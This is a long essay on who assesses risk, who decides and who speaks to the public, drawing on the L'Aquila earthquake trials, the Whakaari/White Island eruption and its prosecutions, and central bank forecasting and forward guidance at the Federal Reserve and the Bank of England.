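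In 1988, Giuseppe Grandori, an earthquake engineer in Milan, and his colleagues studied earthquake swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2% of the time. Grandori thought the figure was probably similar around L'Aquila. Thomas Jordan, the American seismologist who chaired the international commission, told Hall that such a shock can raise the short-term risk of a major earthquake by a factor of 100 to nearly 1,000.

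Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. If such an earthquake happens every 250 to 300 years, the chance of one on an ordinary day is about 1 in 100,000. A 100-fold increase would raise that chance to 0.1%, and a 1,000-fold increase would raise it to 1%. Jordan and colleagues put daily probabilities of this kind below 1%.

Saying there was "no danger" ignores that a swarm multiplies the chance of a strong earthquake. But ordering an evacuation means treating a chance of about 1% as a near certainty, and by Grandori's figure 49 out of 50 such orders would be false alarms. The Major Risks Commission made neither error, but it answered a less useful question. It correctly concluded that a swarm could not count as "a sure precursor of a strong event", which rebutted Giuliani. Residents wanted to know whether to sleep at home.

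The scientists may also have underestimated how much the swarm raised the risk of a stronger earthquake. According to Physics World's *How to forecast an earthquake*, they thought it had not significantly increased the chance of one in the coming days or weeks. Gulia (2016) later wrote that the tremors had significantly increased the daily probability, though not enough to justify evacuating even vulnerable buildings.

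That judgement about evacuation comes from *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010), which combined earthquake probabilities with the costs and benefits of acting. It found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. As an invented example, suppose a city of 70,000 people faces a 0.2% chance tonight of an earthquake that would kill 300 of them if they stayed home. Evacuating everyone would save 0.6 lives on average and, at €100 a person, cost €7 million, or nearly €12 million per life saved. The city may have to repeat the evacuation every night for months. If half the deaths would be among the 7,000 people in the weakest buildings, moving only them would cost €700,000 and save 0.3 lives on average, or about €2.3 million per life saved.

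Spending a night in the car is a minor inconvenience for a family, so sleeping outside is worth doing at a far lower probability of an earthquake than evacuating a city. The solvent had a lower threshold than the hospital gas for the same reason. Families in L'Aquila already slept outside as a precaution. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered his father leading the family out to a small piazza whenever the ground shook at night.

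California dealt with a similar swarm the same month. On 24 March a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault, where the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake was normally about 3 in 100,000 a day. Within four hours a state council of scientists met by telephone and reported that the chance had risen to between 1% and 5% over the next several days, and would fall quickly. A 1991 protocol sets four alert levels, one of which is for that range. No larger earthquake followed. The system had flaws, since the advice took another day to reach the state's regional offices and officials issued no formal public advisory. But the council had estimated the probability, and the scale for interpreting it existed before the emergency.

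### The trial

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook L'Aquila. Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to go outside. Remembering the official assurances, he persuaded them to stay inside. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and collapsed their building, killing his wife and daughter.

In June 2010 the prosecutor Fabio Picuti accused De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers (Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Eva, Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce) of manslaughter. According to Eos, the charges were that they had failed to assess the risk adequately and had falsely reassured the population, contributing to 29 of the deaths. More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter to Italy's president complaining that the men faced charges for failing to predict an earthquake, but Picuti told Hall, "I know they can't predict earthquakes."

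Part of Picuti's case concerned the difference between a hazard and a risk. Seismologists estimate the hazard, which is how strongly the ground may shake. The risk also depends on how many people live in the area and how easily their houses collapse. Picuti argued that Italian law required the advisers to assess the risk. A census that Barberi himself had compiled in 1999 listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila with a medium to high chance of collapse in a major earthquake, yet prosecutors said the meeting had hardly discussed the buildings. Nobody gave residents an estimate of the risk based on both the swarm and the condition of their houses.

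In October 2012 a judge convicted the seven men and sentenced each to six years in prison. On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists. They upheld some of the charges against De Bernardinis but cut his sentence to a suspended two years, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. People outside the court shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction, as Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*. Prosecutors had investigated Bertolaso separately, and a court acquitted him in 2016.

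Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal verdict seemed appropriate because it held responsible the man who had publicly played down the risk. The verdict did not settle whether the scientists had assessed the risk well, since a poor assessment is not necessarily a crime.

The evidence that reassurance kept people indoors comes mainly from survivors and relatives. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, told prosecutors that his family had gone to the castle grounds after the tremor of 30 March. On 5 April they discussed the officials' reassurances and stayed in, "changing our usual habit", and his wife and two daughters died. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* reports that about 30 plaintiffs claimed to have proof that they too had changed their habits because of the reassurance. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*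 (2026), a study of how the disaster affected survivors' economic preferences, also notes that survivors spoke of a false sense of security.

These accounts are specific, and Cora's compares one family's behaviour before and after the reassurance. But people gave them after terrible losses, some while seeking damages, and nobody can know what each family would otherwise have done. They might have stayed in bed anyway if they had felt no strong tremor that night. There is strong evidence that the reassurance influenced a few dozen people, but its effect on the other victims is unknown. Collapsing buildings killed the victims regardless of who gave the advice, and in a separate trial a court convicted the technicians who had renovated a student dormitory where eight people died.

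Officials can also face prosecutors for raising the alarm. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, ordered the evacuation of several Tuscan villages after an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake followed, and prosecutors investigated him for causing panic. Officials who expect trouble whether they warn or reassure the public have good reason to want rules written in advance.

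### The forecasts Italy built

Jordan and colleagues proposed such rules. They distinguished a prediction, which asserts that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives its probability. They saw no reliable way to make short-term predictions and recommended forecasts instead, under an arrangement with three main parts:

- An independent panel of experts would evaluate the forecasting methods, interpret the results and report directly to the head of the Department of Civil Protection.
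- Quantitative, public protocols would say in advance which actions follow when the probability passes a given threshold.
- The department would inform the public continuously, in quiet periods as well as emergencies.

Publishing in quiet periods matters because a figure released only in emergencies would itself cause alarm. People who see the figure every week can tell when it has risen a hundredfold, and an official cannot easily withhold it when it becomes awkward. The protocol would also move the hardest argument, about how much disruption a small chance of an earthquake justifies, to a time when nobody is frightened. The proposal still left the department in charge of speaking to the public, and the panel would answer to the office Bertolaso had held.

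*Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) describes the forecasting system that INGV built. The system combines three statistical models of how earthquakes trigger one another. Every midnight, and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, it calculates the chance of an earthquake in the following week for each of 8,993 squares covering most of the country. The Department of Civil Protection agreed to the one-week period because that suited its work.

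The forecasting system's hardest test was the sequence that began near Amatrice in August 2016 and included a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near Norcia that October. Spassiani and colleagues compared the forecasts for 2013 to 2020 with 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. The system forecast too few, mainly during that sequence. After a very strong shock, the instruments miss many of the small tremors that the models depend on. The forecasts matched events much better when the researchers left out the day after each of the six strongest shocks. The system is therefore likely to underestimate the danger in the first hours after a strong earthquake, when rescuers are entering damaged buildings. In a 2017 talk, Warner Marzocchi, one of the system's developers, judged its forecasts of the sequence's largest earthquakes reliable and skilful.

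Italy has not carried out the recommendation to keep the public informed with these forecasts. Since 2015 INGV has sent them only to the Major Risks Commission, every four months and daily during important sequences. Spassiani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the system was not open to the public, mainly because the law is unclear about the responsibilities of scientists who deliver such information. *Modeling the Asymptotic Behavior of Higher-Order Aftershocks with Deep Learning* (2024) notes that New Zealand and the United States publish forecasts. In Italy, a family deciding where to sleep during a swarm would still depend on officials to pass on what scientists know.

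### Whether the scientists should have spoken

Some scientists concluded from the trial that they should stay away from the public. Boschi told Hall that he used to give journalists his opinion but had stopped, and that "scientists have to shut up". Jordan gave a principled version of this view, saying that scientists should present information about hazards and that decision-makers should combine it with other information to choose what to do. A seismologist who tells a city to sleep outdoors has made a judgement about cost and disruption that decision-makers should make.

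Five of the six scientists took no part in the public messaging on 31 March, so the public heard De Bernardinis's version instead. The five were still put on trial. Selvaggi worried about researchers being prosecuted because of how officials and journalists translate their work, which is a reason for scientists to publish their own words.

Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial* argued the opposite, that those who assess a risk must also explain it. Fearnley, a lecturer in environmental hazards, adds as a reason that people make some of the decisions about a warning themselves. Bertolaso could decide whether to evacuate L'Aquila, but only the Vittorinis could decide whether to sleep in their car, and they needed the estimate as much as he did.

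Having the scientists speak for themselves would have helped only if they had something useful to say. Barberi was at the press conference, and his presence did not undo the reassurance. An accurate statement that the swarm was not a sure sign of a larger earthquake might have reassured people almost as much. John Mutter, a Columbia University seismologist who refused to sign the letter supporting the defendants, thought the scientists should have reminded people of their earthquake drills. The department could have agreed on that advice years earlier, so that repeating it required no new decision.

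Assessors should therefore publish their own findings, including a numerical estimate, before or alongside any official's announcement, and leave new orders to the department. On 31 March the scientists could have written that the chance of a destructive earthquake in the next few days was perhaps 1% or 2%, far above normal, that most swarms end without one, and that many of the city's old masonry buildings might not survive one. The department could have added its standing advice to leave the house after a strong tremor at night. Grandori's estimate had been in print for 21 years, but INGV had no routine forecasts. It began producing them, as a scientific test, on the morning of 7 April.

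## The Whakaari/White Island eruption of 2019

Scientists monitoring Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, published their own findings and warned that the volcano could erupt without notice. In L'Aquila, by contrast, an official had reassured the public before the scientists met. Companies kept taking tourists into Whakaari's crater, because nobody clearly had the job of deciding whether the danger was acceptable. The volcano erupted at 2:11 p.m. on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two died, and the other 25 were seriously injured.

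Whakaari lies 48 kilometres off the coast and is New Zealand's most active volcano. It is prone to explosions in which magma or volcanic gas heats underground water until it bursts out with ash and rock. The mixture often collapses and spreads over the ground as a hot, fast current. According to the High Court judgment in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025), the 2019 current covered the crater floor in less than a minute. GNS Science, the government research institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, assumed that 95% of people caught in such a current would die.

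### What an alert level leaves out

GNS gives every volcano an alert level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Activity | Most likely hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unrest | Those of any volcanic area |
| 1 | Minor unrest | Unrest hazards, such as gas |
| 2 | Moderate to heightened unrest | Unrest hazards, with potential for eruption |
| 3 | Minor eruption | Eruption hazards near the vent |
| 4 | Moderate eruption | Eruption hazards on and near the volcano |
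| 5 | Major eruption | Eruption hazards on and beyond the volcano |

The volcanic alert level describes what a volcano is doing now. A rise from 1 to 2 implies that an eruption has become more likely, but GNS does not attach a probability to either level. The level also doesn't account for where people are. A farmer ten kilometres from a volcano at Level 3 may be in no danger, while a tourist beside Whakaari's crater lake could die in an eruption that begins while the alert level is 1 and harms nobody on the mainland. In April 2016, Whakaari erupted while at Level 1 and a pyroclastic current covered 95% of the tourist trail, but the island was empty because it was ten at night.

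Three days after the 2019 disaster, GNS lowered the volcanic alert level to 2 because the eruption had stopped, but in the same update it put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50% to 60%. Its volcanologist Geoff Kilgour told the public that the level "is not a forecasting tool", according to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019). GNS's risk modeller Deligne (2019) estimated that an eruption was about a hundred times less likely in early December, when the level was also 2, than on 16 December.

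### The bulletins before the eruption

GNS raised Whakaari's alert level to 2 in late June 2019 and lowered it again within days. On 30 October it reported that some measurements had risen and that it was unsure what this meant. On 18 November it raised the level to 2 again and warned that Whakaari might be entering a period "where eruptive activity is more likely than normal", and that eruptions could come with little or no warning.

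GNS staff were more reassuring when they spoke to people directly. On 18 November a GNS volcanologist told Radio New Zealand that tour groups could still visit. GNS told a duty officer at the national emergency agency that the increase in activity was very small and that there was "no higher risk for people visiting the Island". The officer concluded that no action was needed.

In its last bulletin before the eruption, on 3 December, GNS described a vent throwing mud 20 to 30 metres into the air on the far side of the crater lake. GNS wrote that this activity "does not pose a direct hazard to visitors", and repeated that an eruption might be more likely than normal. The two statements are compatible, because the mud was too far away to hit visitors but an eruption could reach them. But White Island Tours, which carried most of the tourists, took the bulletin as reassurance that it could continue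 its tours, according to evidence reported in Tourism Ticker's *Inquest* (2026).

On the evening of 8 December the instruments recorded a large spike in seismic energy. GNS drafted another bulletin the next day, keeping the level at 2, but the volcano erupted before it was published.

### The danger to a person on the island

GNS had a better measure of the danger to people, which it used to protect its own staff. In 2012 another volcano, Tongariro, erupted minutes after GNS scientists left the vent. GNS then developed a way to estimate the hourly risk of death at different distances from a vent. Its volcanologists each estimate the chance of an eruption over the coming weeks, and GNS combines their answers into a deliberately cautious figure. It then estimates the chance that flying rocks or a hot current would reach each spot and kill someone there.

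Staff can work under standard procedures where the estimated risk of death is below 1 in 100,000 an hour. Above that, they need approval from the head of volcanology, and above 1 in 10,000 from a divisional director as well. Nobody may go where the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 an hour.

GNS drew the results for Whakaari as a ring on an internal map, and its staff needed special approval to go inside it. According to trial evidence that Moore accepted, the ring grew from 220 metres on 30 September to 520 metres in early December. The sea is only about 700 metres from the lake. The tours walked to the lake's edge, so tourists were paying to enter an area that GNS scientists could not enter without permission.

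Nobody had given the tourists an estimate of their risk. The British volcanologist Sir Stephen Sparks calculated one for the 2023 trial, as reported in SunLive's *UK volcanologist weighs in on Whakaari eruption*. He assumed a 30% chance of an eruption in a year, and that tour groups were on the island for 1,350 of the year's 8,736 hours. The chance that an eruption would catch a group was therefore:

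30% × (1,350 ÷ 8,736) = about 5% a year

Sparks said that British rules of thumb for industrial sites limit the risk of a mass-casualty accident to about 1 in 100,000. The risk on the tours was about 5,000 times that limit.

Sparks put a tourist's chance of being present during a dangerous eruption at roughly 1 in 10,000 for a single visit of just over an hour, and said that anyone present would have quite a high chance of death or serious injury. His figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate; spreading the 30% evenly over the year gives about 1 in 23,000 for a 75-minute visit. Even at that lower probability, if half the people caught in an eruption die, as happened in 2019, the risk of death is about 1 in 60,000 an hour. A GNS employee would have needed the head of volcanology's approval to take that risk.

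Sparks said that by December GNS's estimate of the chance of an explosion had risen about 3.5 times since late September, though the experts' individual estimates varied widely. If the chance on 16 December was still near 50% a day, Deligne's comparison implies that the chance of an eruption in early December was about 0.5% a day, or roughly 1 in 4,000 during a 75-minute visit.

### Who could have stopped the tours

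Several organisations could have stopped the tours or pressed for them to stop, but each relied on someone else to judge the danger:

| Organisation | What it could do | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Whakaari Management, the owners' company | Refuse a licence, or end one after a serious breach | The operators' safety plans and the government agencies |
| Tour operators | Cancel a trip | GNS's alert level and their guides' experience |
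| WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator | Approve safety auditors and prosecute unregistered operators | The auditors |
| Bay of Plenty emergency managers | Advise operators to stop, approach the owners or seek an emergency declaration | GNS's advice and the operators' agreement |
| National emergency agency | Advise ministers and co-ordinate a response | GNS's advice |

The Buttle family had owned the island since 1935 and earned close to NZ$1 million a year from licences. Their company knew that GNS could calculate the risk to tour groups, and suggested that the operators pay for such a study. None did, and the company did not commission one itself.

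For 30 years the operators had decided for themselves when to visit, the Bay of Plenty Times reported. They did respond to specific warnings. When GNS told White Island Tours about a swarm of earthquakes in May 2019, the company cancelled that day's tours. But Tim Barrow, a director and chief pilot of the helicopter company Volcanic Air, told the inquest that, in hindsight, his company had been wrong to rely so heavily on the alert level.

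The region's emergency managers came closest to having responsibility for the decision on visits. Under their Whakaari plan, their controller would decide when the danger to the public was too great, after consulting GNS, the police and the operators. The plan did not define "too great". The controller was to bear in mind the cost to the operators, though with a primary focus on safety, and to try first to reach agreement with them. An emergency declaration was the last resort and would lapse after seven days unless extended. In their standard message, the managers urged operators to consider the latest information "when making the decision to visit", which left that decision with the companies.

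WorkSafe thought it could not judge how dangerous a volcano was. After the 2016 eruption, officials met to reassure ministers that visitors were safe. A WorkSafe official wrote afterwards that the regulator would not routinely inspect the tours, and that the island was not necessarily unsafe for tourists just because GNS had stopped sending its own workers. The head of civil defence told the minister that the existing law gave "adequate protections".

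New Zealand requires companies that sell risky outdoor activities to pass a safety audit and register. WorkSafe registered White Island Tours twice for "walking on a live volcano". The lawyer David Laurenson later reviewed WorkSafe's work for the government, and MBIE, the business ministry, published the results. He found that neither auditing firm had used anyone qualified to assess volcanic danger, and that one had relied on a mountain guide. For the 2017 audit, WorkSafe had accepted the lack of a volcano expert because White Island Tours already had GNS as its technical adviser.

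WorkSafe told Volcanic Air in 2014 that it did not need to register, but reversed its position in 2017. It then left one operator's query unanswered for over a year. On 18 November 2019, the day GNS raised the alert level, WorkSafe confirmed that the helicopter companies had to register and asked for progress "in a reasonable time-frame". Laurenson called the delay unjustified.

### The trials and the inquest

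WorkSafe charged 13 companies, agencies and individuals. Judges dismissed the charges against six of them, including the national emergency agency and the three Buttle brothers. Six others pleaded guilty, including all five tour operators. White Island Tours was fined NZ$517,000 and ordered to pay NZ$5 million in reparations, according to the Rotorua Daily Post.

GNS was the sixth to plead guilty, but the charge concerned its duty to its own workers. A court dismissed the charge that GNS had put other people at risk, so the assessor's conviction did not establish that it had failed the tourists.

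The owners' company was the only defendant convicted after a trial. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited*, Thomas (2023) held that the company had controlled the workplace and should have ordered a risk assessment after the 2016 eruption at the latest. He fined it NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million in reparations. Moore quashed the conviction in February 2025, ruling that the company had only granted access to the island and had not managed the tours. He thought that even if it had owed a duty, it could reasonably have relied on the emergency managers and on White Island Tours' audits.

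WorkSafe had argued at the appeal that the emergency managers' plan covered only readiness and response, not reducing the risk. Moore disagreed, so five years after the eruption the regulator and a judge still differed over which public body had been responsible for the overall danger to visitors. Moore wrote that the 47 people "should never have been there" and blamed multiple systemic failures.

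The coroner's inquest began in October 2025 and was still hearing evidence a year later, so it has not yet made findings. Three survivors testified that they had not understood the risks of visiting. A former operator said he probably would have stopped after the 2016 eruption had he known then what he knows now. Paul Quinn, a former chair of White Island Tours, said WorkSafe should have been the first to be prosecuted. RNZ (2025) reported that Anna Adams, the lawyer for the families and survivors, asked whether it was ever appropriate to run tours at Level 2.

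### Whether GNS should have stated the risk

GNS left decisions about access to others partly because it had no power to close the island and the regional plan gave that judgement to the emergency managers. Its experts had calculated eruption likelihoods since 2013 as part of internal safety procedures for staff (Deligne, 2019, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*). GNS also held that acceptable risk depends on who takes it and why. For example, a tourist goes once, a guide goes every day, and a scientist may bring back information that saves lives.

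These are good reasons for GNS not to decide whether tours should run, but weaker reasons for it to withhold the estimate. Telling operators that an eruption was several times more likely than in September, and that GNS staff now needed permission to go within 520 metres of the crater, would have been risk assessment. Someone else would still have decided whether to cancel tours. GNS could have explained that the numbers were uncertain, as it did when it published them after the eruption.

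GNS also took some part in the decision. Its statement "Tour groups can still visit" was a judgment about access, much like "safe to release" in a report on an AI model. "No higher risk" was an assessment, but it contradicted that day's bulletin, in which GNS warned that an eruption might be more likely than normal. Officials and operators therefore received reassurance in plain words, while the contrary evidence was in technical bulletins and on an internal map.

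Moore thought it likely that a proper assessment and better consultation with GNS would have reduced the danger to tourists, and plausible that tours would have stopped after 2016. Publishing the estimate might not have stopped them, because many people would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for a remarkable day out, as mountaineers accept greater ones. An individual tourist cannot weigh the 5% yearly chance of a disaster involving a whole group, so someone responsible for all the tours has to do that, using a limit set in advance.

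New Zealand already separated risk assessment from decision-making on public conservation land. The Department of Conservation sets risk thresholds for visitor sites on that land, and GNS Science (2025) describes how analysts should estimate the risk to compare with those thresholds. Whakaari is private land, so the department had no say there.

### What changed afterwards

Within days of the eruption, GNS published a kind of map it had previously kept for staff. The map showed how the risk of death fell with distance from the crater and marked a red zone that GNS's own staff would not enter. According to GeoNet, GNS's monitoring service, GNS volcanologist Graham Leonard said the institute had given the map to the police to help them decide about the safety of their personnel. The police were responsible for that decision and had a numerical risk estimate for a clearly defined question.

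The alert scale still describes activity rather than danger. GNS, now part of Earth Sciences New Zealand, raised Whakaari's alert level from 2 to 3 on 21 October 2026, when the volcano began erupting ash. News Wire's *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3* (2026) reported that boats had to stay two nautical miles clear. GeoNet's *Volcanic Activity Bulletins* show that the level went back to 2 once the eruption ended. The warnings have become more specific, however. In a 2025 bulletin, GeoNet wrote that sudden explosions could affect the crater floor.

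The scientists now know less about the volcano than they did in 2019. After WorkSafe laid its charges, the owners' company withdrew GNS's permission to land, so GNS could no longer maintain its instruments there. It now relies on remote cameras, satellite images and periodic flights. When GNS lowered the alert level to 2 in 2025, it said the level partly reflected the uncertainty caused by having no sensors on the island.

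The government amended the adventure activity rules to give WorkSafe more power to suspend, cancel or refuse an operator's registration, though operators still qualify by passing an audit. The law firm Simpson Grierson's *Whakaari Management Ltd wins appeal* explained that Moore's ruling narrowed the duties of landowners, who are not automatically responsible for the safety of a workplace on their land. The position of public advisers is less certain. The judgment that cleared the national emergency agency referred to a distinction between doing work and the product of that work. The High Court essentially rejected that distinction in an unrelated case in 2025, according to Scoop's *High Court Decision*, so agencies that produce advice may find it harder to rely on in future.

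There is still no rule on whether tourists may return. Survivors and bereaved families asked the government in October 2025 to take control of the island and keep the public off it. A year later, a court-appointed hazards expert told the inquest that tours should not resume, because protective gear cannot make them safe and steam-driven eruptions can come with little or no warning.

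## How central banks forecast, decide and speak

A central bank forecasts the economy, sets interest rates and explains both to the public, so it is clear who is responsible. At Whakaari, by contrast, several organisations could have stopped the tours, but none was clearly responsible for doing so. Supporters of combined bodies often cite central banks as proof that one organisation can assess, decide and speak.

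Setting interest rates ties forecasting, deciding and speaking together. When a central bank raises its interest rate, loans cost more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly, but most of this takes a year or two. Officials who waited for inflation to appear would always act too late, so they have to rely on a forecast. What they say also affects the outcome, because a shopkeeper who trusts that inflation will stay at 2% raises prices by less than one who expects 8%. Central banks' record is good on the whole. British inflation passed 24% in 1975, but it mostly stayed near its target from the early 1990s until 2021, helped by cheap imports and a run of mild shocks.

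### The Federal Reserve's two forecasts

The US Federal Reserve assigns assessment and decision-making to different people within one organisation. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) makes the decisions. Nineteen officials take part in its meetings, and twelve of them vote. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) describes its routine. Before each of the eight meetings a year, staff economists, who have no vote, circulate a forecast, alternative scenarios and policy options. At four of the meetings, participants also submit their own projections, which the committee publishes the same day. Minutes of each meeting come out three weeks later.

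The committee can depart from the staff forecast, and outsiders will not know by how much until the Fed releases that forecast about five years later. The staff's view therefore cannot embarrass the committee at the time, whereas a published opinion from the European Food Safety Authority can embarrass the European Commission. Once the forecasts are released, economists can check whether the staff or the committee was right.

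Christina Romer and David Romer did so in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), using forecasts from 1979 to 2001. They asked how someone who had both forecasts should combine them to predict what actually happened:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast

If the committee's members know something that the staff do not, their forecasts should help predict outcomes even when the staff forecasts are already known. Romer and Romer found that the best predictions of inflation and unemployment gave the staff forecast a weight close to 1 and the committee's a weight close to 0. So if the staff forecast 3% inflation and the committee 3.6%, the best guess was still about 3%. Romer and Romer also found signs that the committee set tighter policy than usual when it expected more inflation than the staff did. Its members seem to have acted on adjustments that contained little or no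 useful information.

There are a few reasons not to conclude that committees should simply adopt staff forecasts. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff in recent years, and that they added more value when conditions were bad or uncertain. The committee's forecasts also rest on different assumptions from the staff's, since each participant assumes the interest rates they think appropriate. In *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012), Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent suggested that members may publish a bad case they want to guard against instead of their best guess.

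In a newer test, Ortiz and Rodrigo checked whether several measures of the committee's views improved forecasts of American growth from a model that already used 123 public data series. Neither the published projections nor the committee's statement about the balance of risks helped. Adding a measure of disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote cut the forecasting error by about 4% over 70 quarters from late 2008 to early 2026. The gain is small, and one of their other measures of disagreement did not reproduce it. If it holds up, though, a committee that publishes only its agreed view leaves out information that outsiders could use.

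### The Bank of England's single forecast

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, five from inside the Bank and four from outside. It has been responsible for both the Bank's forecast and the policy decision. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, reviewed the Bank's methods at its request and sat in on the meetings. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the MPC carries out both tasks.

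Five or six weeks before a decision, staff begin updating the previous forecast with new data. The members then question it in a series of meetings and add their own judgements. In recent years, for example, they decided that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, and changed the forecast to match. They sign it off in the week before they vote. A member can vote against the interest rate decision but has no formal way to dissent from the forecast.

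The public therefore gets one forecast and cannot easily tell which parts came from the staff and which from the policymakers who must use it to justify their decision. The forecast is also conditional, meaning it shows what would happen if certain assumptions held. The most important is that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, whether or not the MPC agrees.

Basing forecasts on the interest rates that markets expect can produce strange messages. In November 2022 markets expected the Bank of England's rate to peak at about 5.25%. On that assumption, its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) forecast that inflation would fall to 1.4% in two years and to zero in three, far below the 2% target. The forecast implied that the MPC thought 5.25% was too high, and the governor said so at the press conference. The following August, because inflation had been stubborn, the MPC raised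 the rate to 5.25%.

The Bank had commissioned the review because its forecasts had gone badly wrong. In August 2021 the MPC expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. Bernanke found that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly, and thought large errors were probably inevitable given the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

He was more critical of the Bank's tools. Some key software was out of date. The main economic model, called COMPASS, assumed that people always expect inflation of 2% in the long run, so its simulated inflation tended to return to 2%. Such a model cannot show officials that the public is losing faith in the target. Staff and members corrected for its faults by hand and carried their corrections over from one forecast to the next, which could hide changes in the economy.

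Bernanke made twelve recommendations, including these:

- Staff should point out significant forecast errors and their causes, and discuss them regularly with the MPC.
- The MPC should publish alternative scenarios, such as what it would do if inflation proved more persistent.
- It should put less emphasis on the central forecast, and warn readers when it disagrees with the assumptions behind it.
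- It should drop the fan charts, the shaded diagrams that showed a range of possible outcomes, because they told the public little.

None of the recommendations would take the forecast away from the committee. Bernanke also deferred the more radical step of having the MPC publish its own interest rate forecast, as several other central banks do. The Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all twelve recommendations, and its new deputy governor presented a plan that November in Lombardelli (2024), *Managing the present, shaping the future*. The Bank published two alternative scenarios in May 2025. Since November 2025 each member has explained their vote in a paragraph of the minutes under their own name, so readers can see how the members weigh the same evidence.

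### Forecasts and promises

A central bank can change the economy just by talking. The interest rate on a long loan depends on what lenders expect short-term rates to be over its life. If they expect 1% this year and 3% next year, a two-year loan will cost about 2% a year. If the central bank convinces them that it will keep its rate at 1% for both years, the loan will cost about 1% a year, even though the central bank has not changed its rate. Central bankers call this forward guidance, and they relied on it after 2008, when their rates were close to zero.

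A central bank's statement about future interest rates can be either a forecast or a promise. In a 2012 paper, Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues called the first kind Delphic, after the Greek oracle, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. Suppose a central bank says it expects to keep rates near zero for two years. If this is a forecast, it implies that the economy will stay weak, and a firm might cancel a new factory. If the bank is promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovers, the same firm might build the factory. The bank should revise a forecast whenever the evidence changes, but a promise limits its freedom to change course.

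In 2013 the Fed and the Bank of England both had trouble with this distinction.

**The taper tantrum.** The Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. On 22 May 2013 Bernanke told Congress that the Fed might slow its purchases in the next few meetings if the economy kept improving. In June he added that they could end around the middle of 2014. He insisted that raising the Fed's short-term rate was a separate matter and still far off, but many investors took the plan to slow purchases as a sign that rates would rise sooner. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.9% to about 3% by early September, and the Indian rupee lost about a fifth of its value against the dollar.

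The average rate on a new 30-year American mortgage rose from 3.35% to 4.58%, which raised the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan from about $880 to $1,020. The Fed had not yet reduced its bond purchases. It made its first cut, of $10 billion a month, in December, and did not raise its short-term rate until December 2015. Bernanke had given a conditional forecast of the Fed's own actions, but investors took it as a change of policy.

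**The 7% threshold.** In August 2013 the MPC, under its new governor, Mark Carney, said it would not raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a worry. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the MPC expected it to take about three years to reach the threshold, but it took about six months. The rate was 7.1% in the unemployment figures published in January 2014 and 6.9% in those published in April. The committee had expected output per worker to recover, so that firms could grow without hiring much, but they hired more people instead.

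In February 2014 the MPC replaced the threshold with a wider set of indicators. It had always said that unemployment reaching 7% would only make it reconsider rates, but households and companies had heard a simple number. In June Carney suggested that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, but rates did not. An MP, Pat McFadden, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The MPC next changed the rate in August 2016, when it made a cut, and did not raise it until November 2017.

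People who borrowed in 2013 because of the guidance did well, since rates stayed low for longer than the MPC had implied. The forecast behind the guidance was wrong. Jordan and colleagues wanted officials to agree in advance what they would do when the probability of an earthquake passed a threshold. The 7% episode shows that such a rule works only as well as the measure it uses, and that whoever writes it needs to say whether passing the threshold triggers an action or only a review.

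### Britain's budget forecaster

For tax and spending, Britain instead gave the forecast to a separate body. Until 2010 the Treasury wrote the official economic forecasts, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who also decided the budget, had the final say on them. On 17 May 2010 the new Chancellor, George Osborne, announced this body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR).

In *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer*, Osborne said that ministers had been unable to resist the temptation "to fiddle the figures". Over the past ten years, he said, the Treasury's growth forecasts had been out by £13 billion on average and its forecasts of the deficit three years ahead by £40 billion, nearly always because they were too optimistic. In future, governments would have to "fix the budget to fit the figures". Osborne was attacking his predecessors, and large errors alone don't prove cheating,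 but they are harder to attribute to bad luck when they nearly always favour the government.

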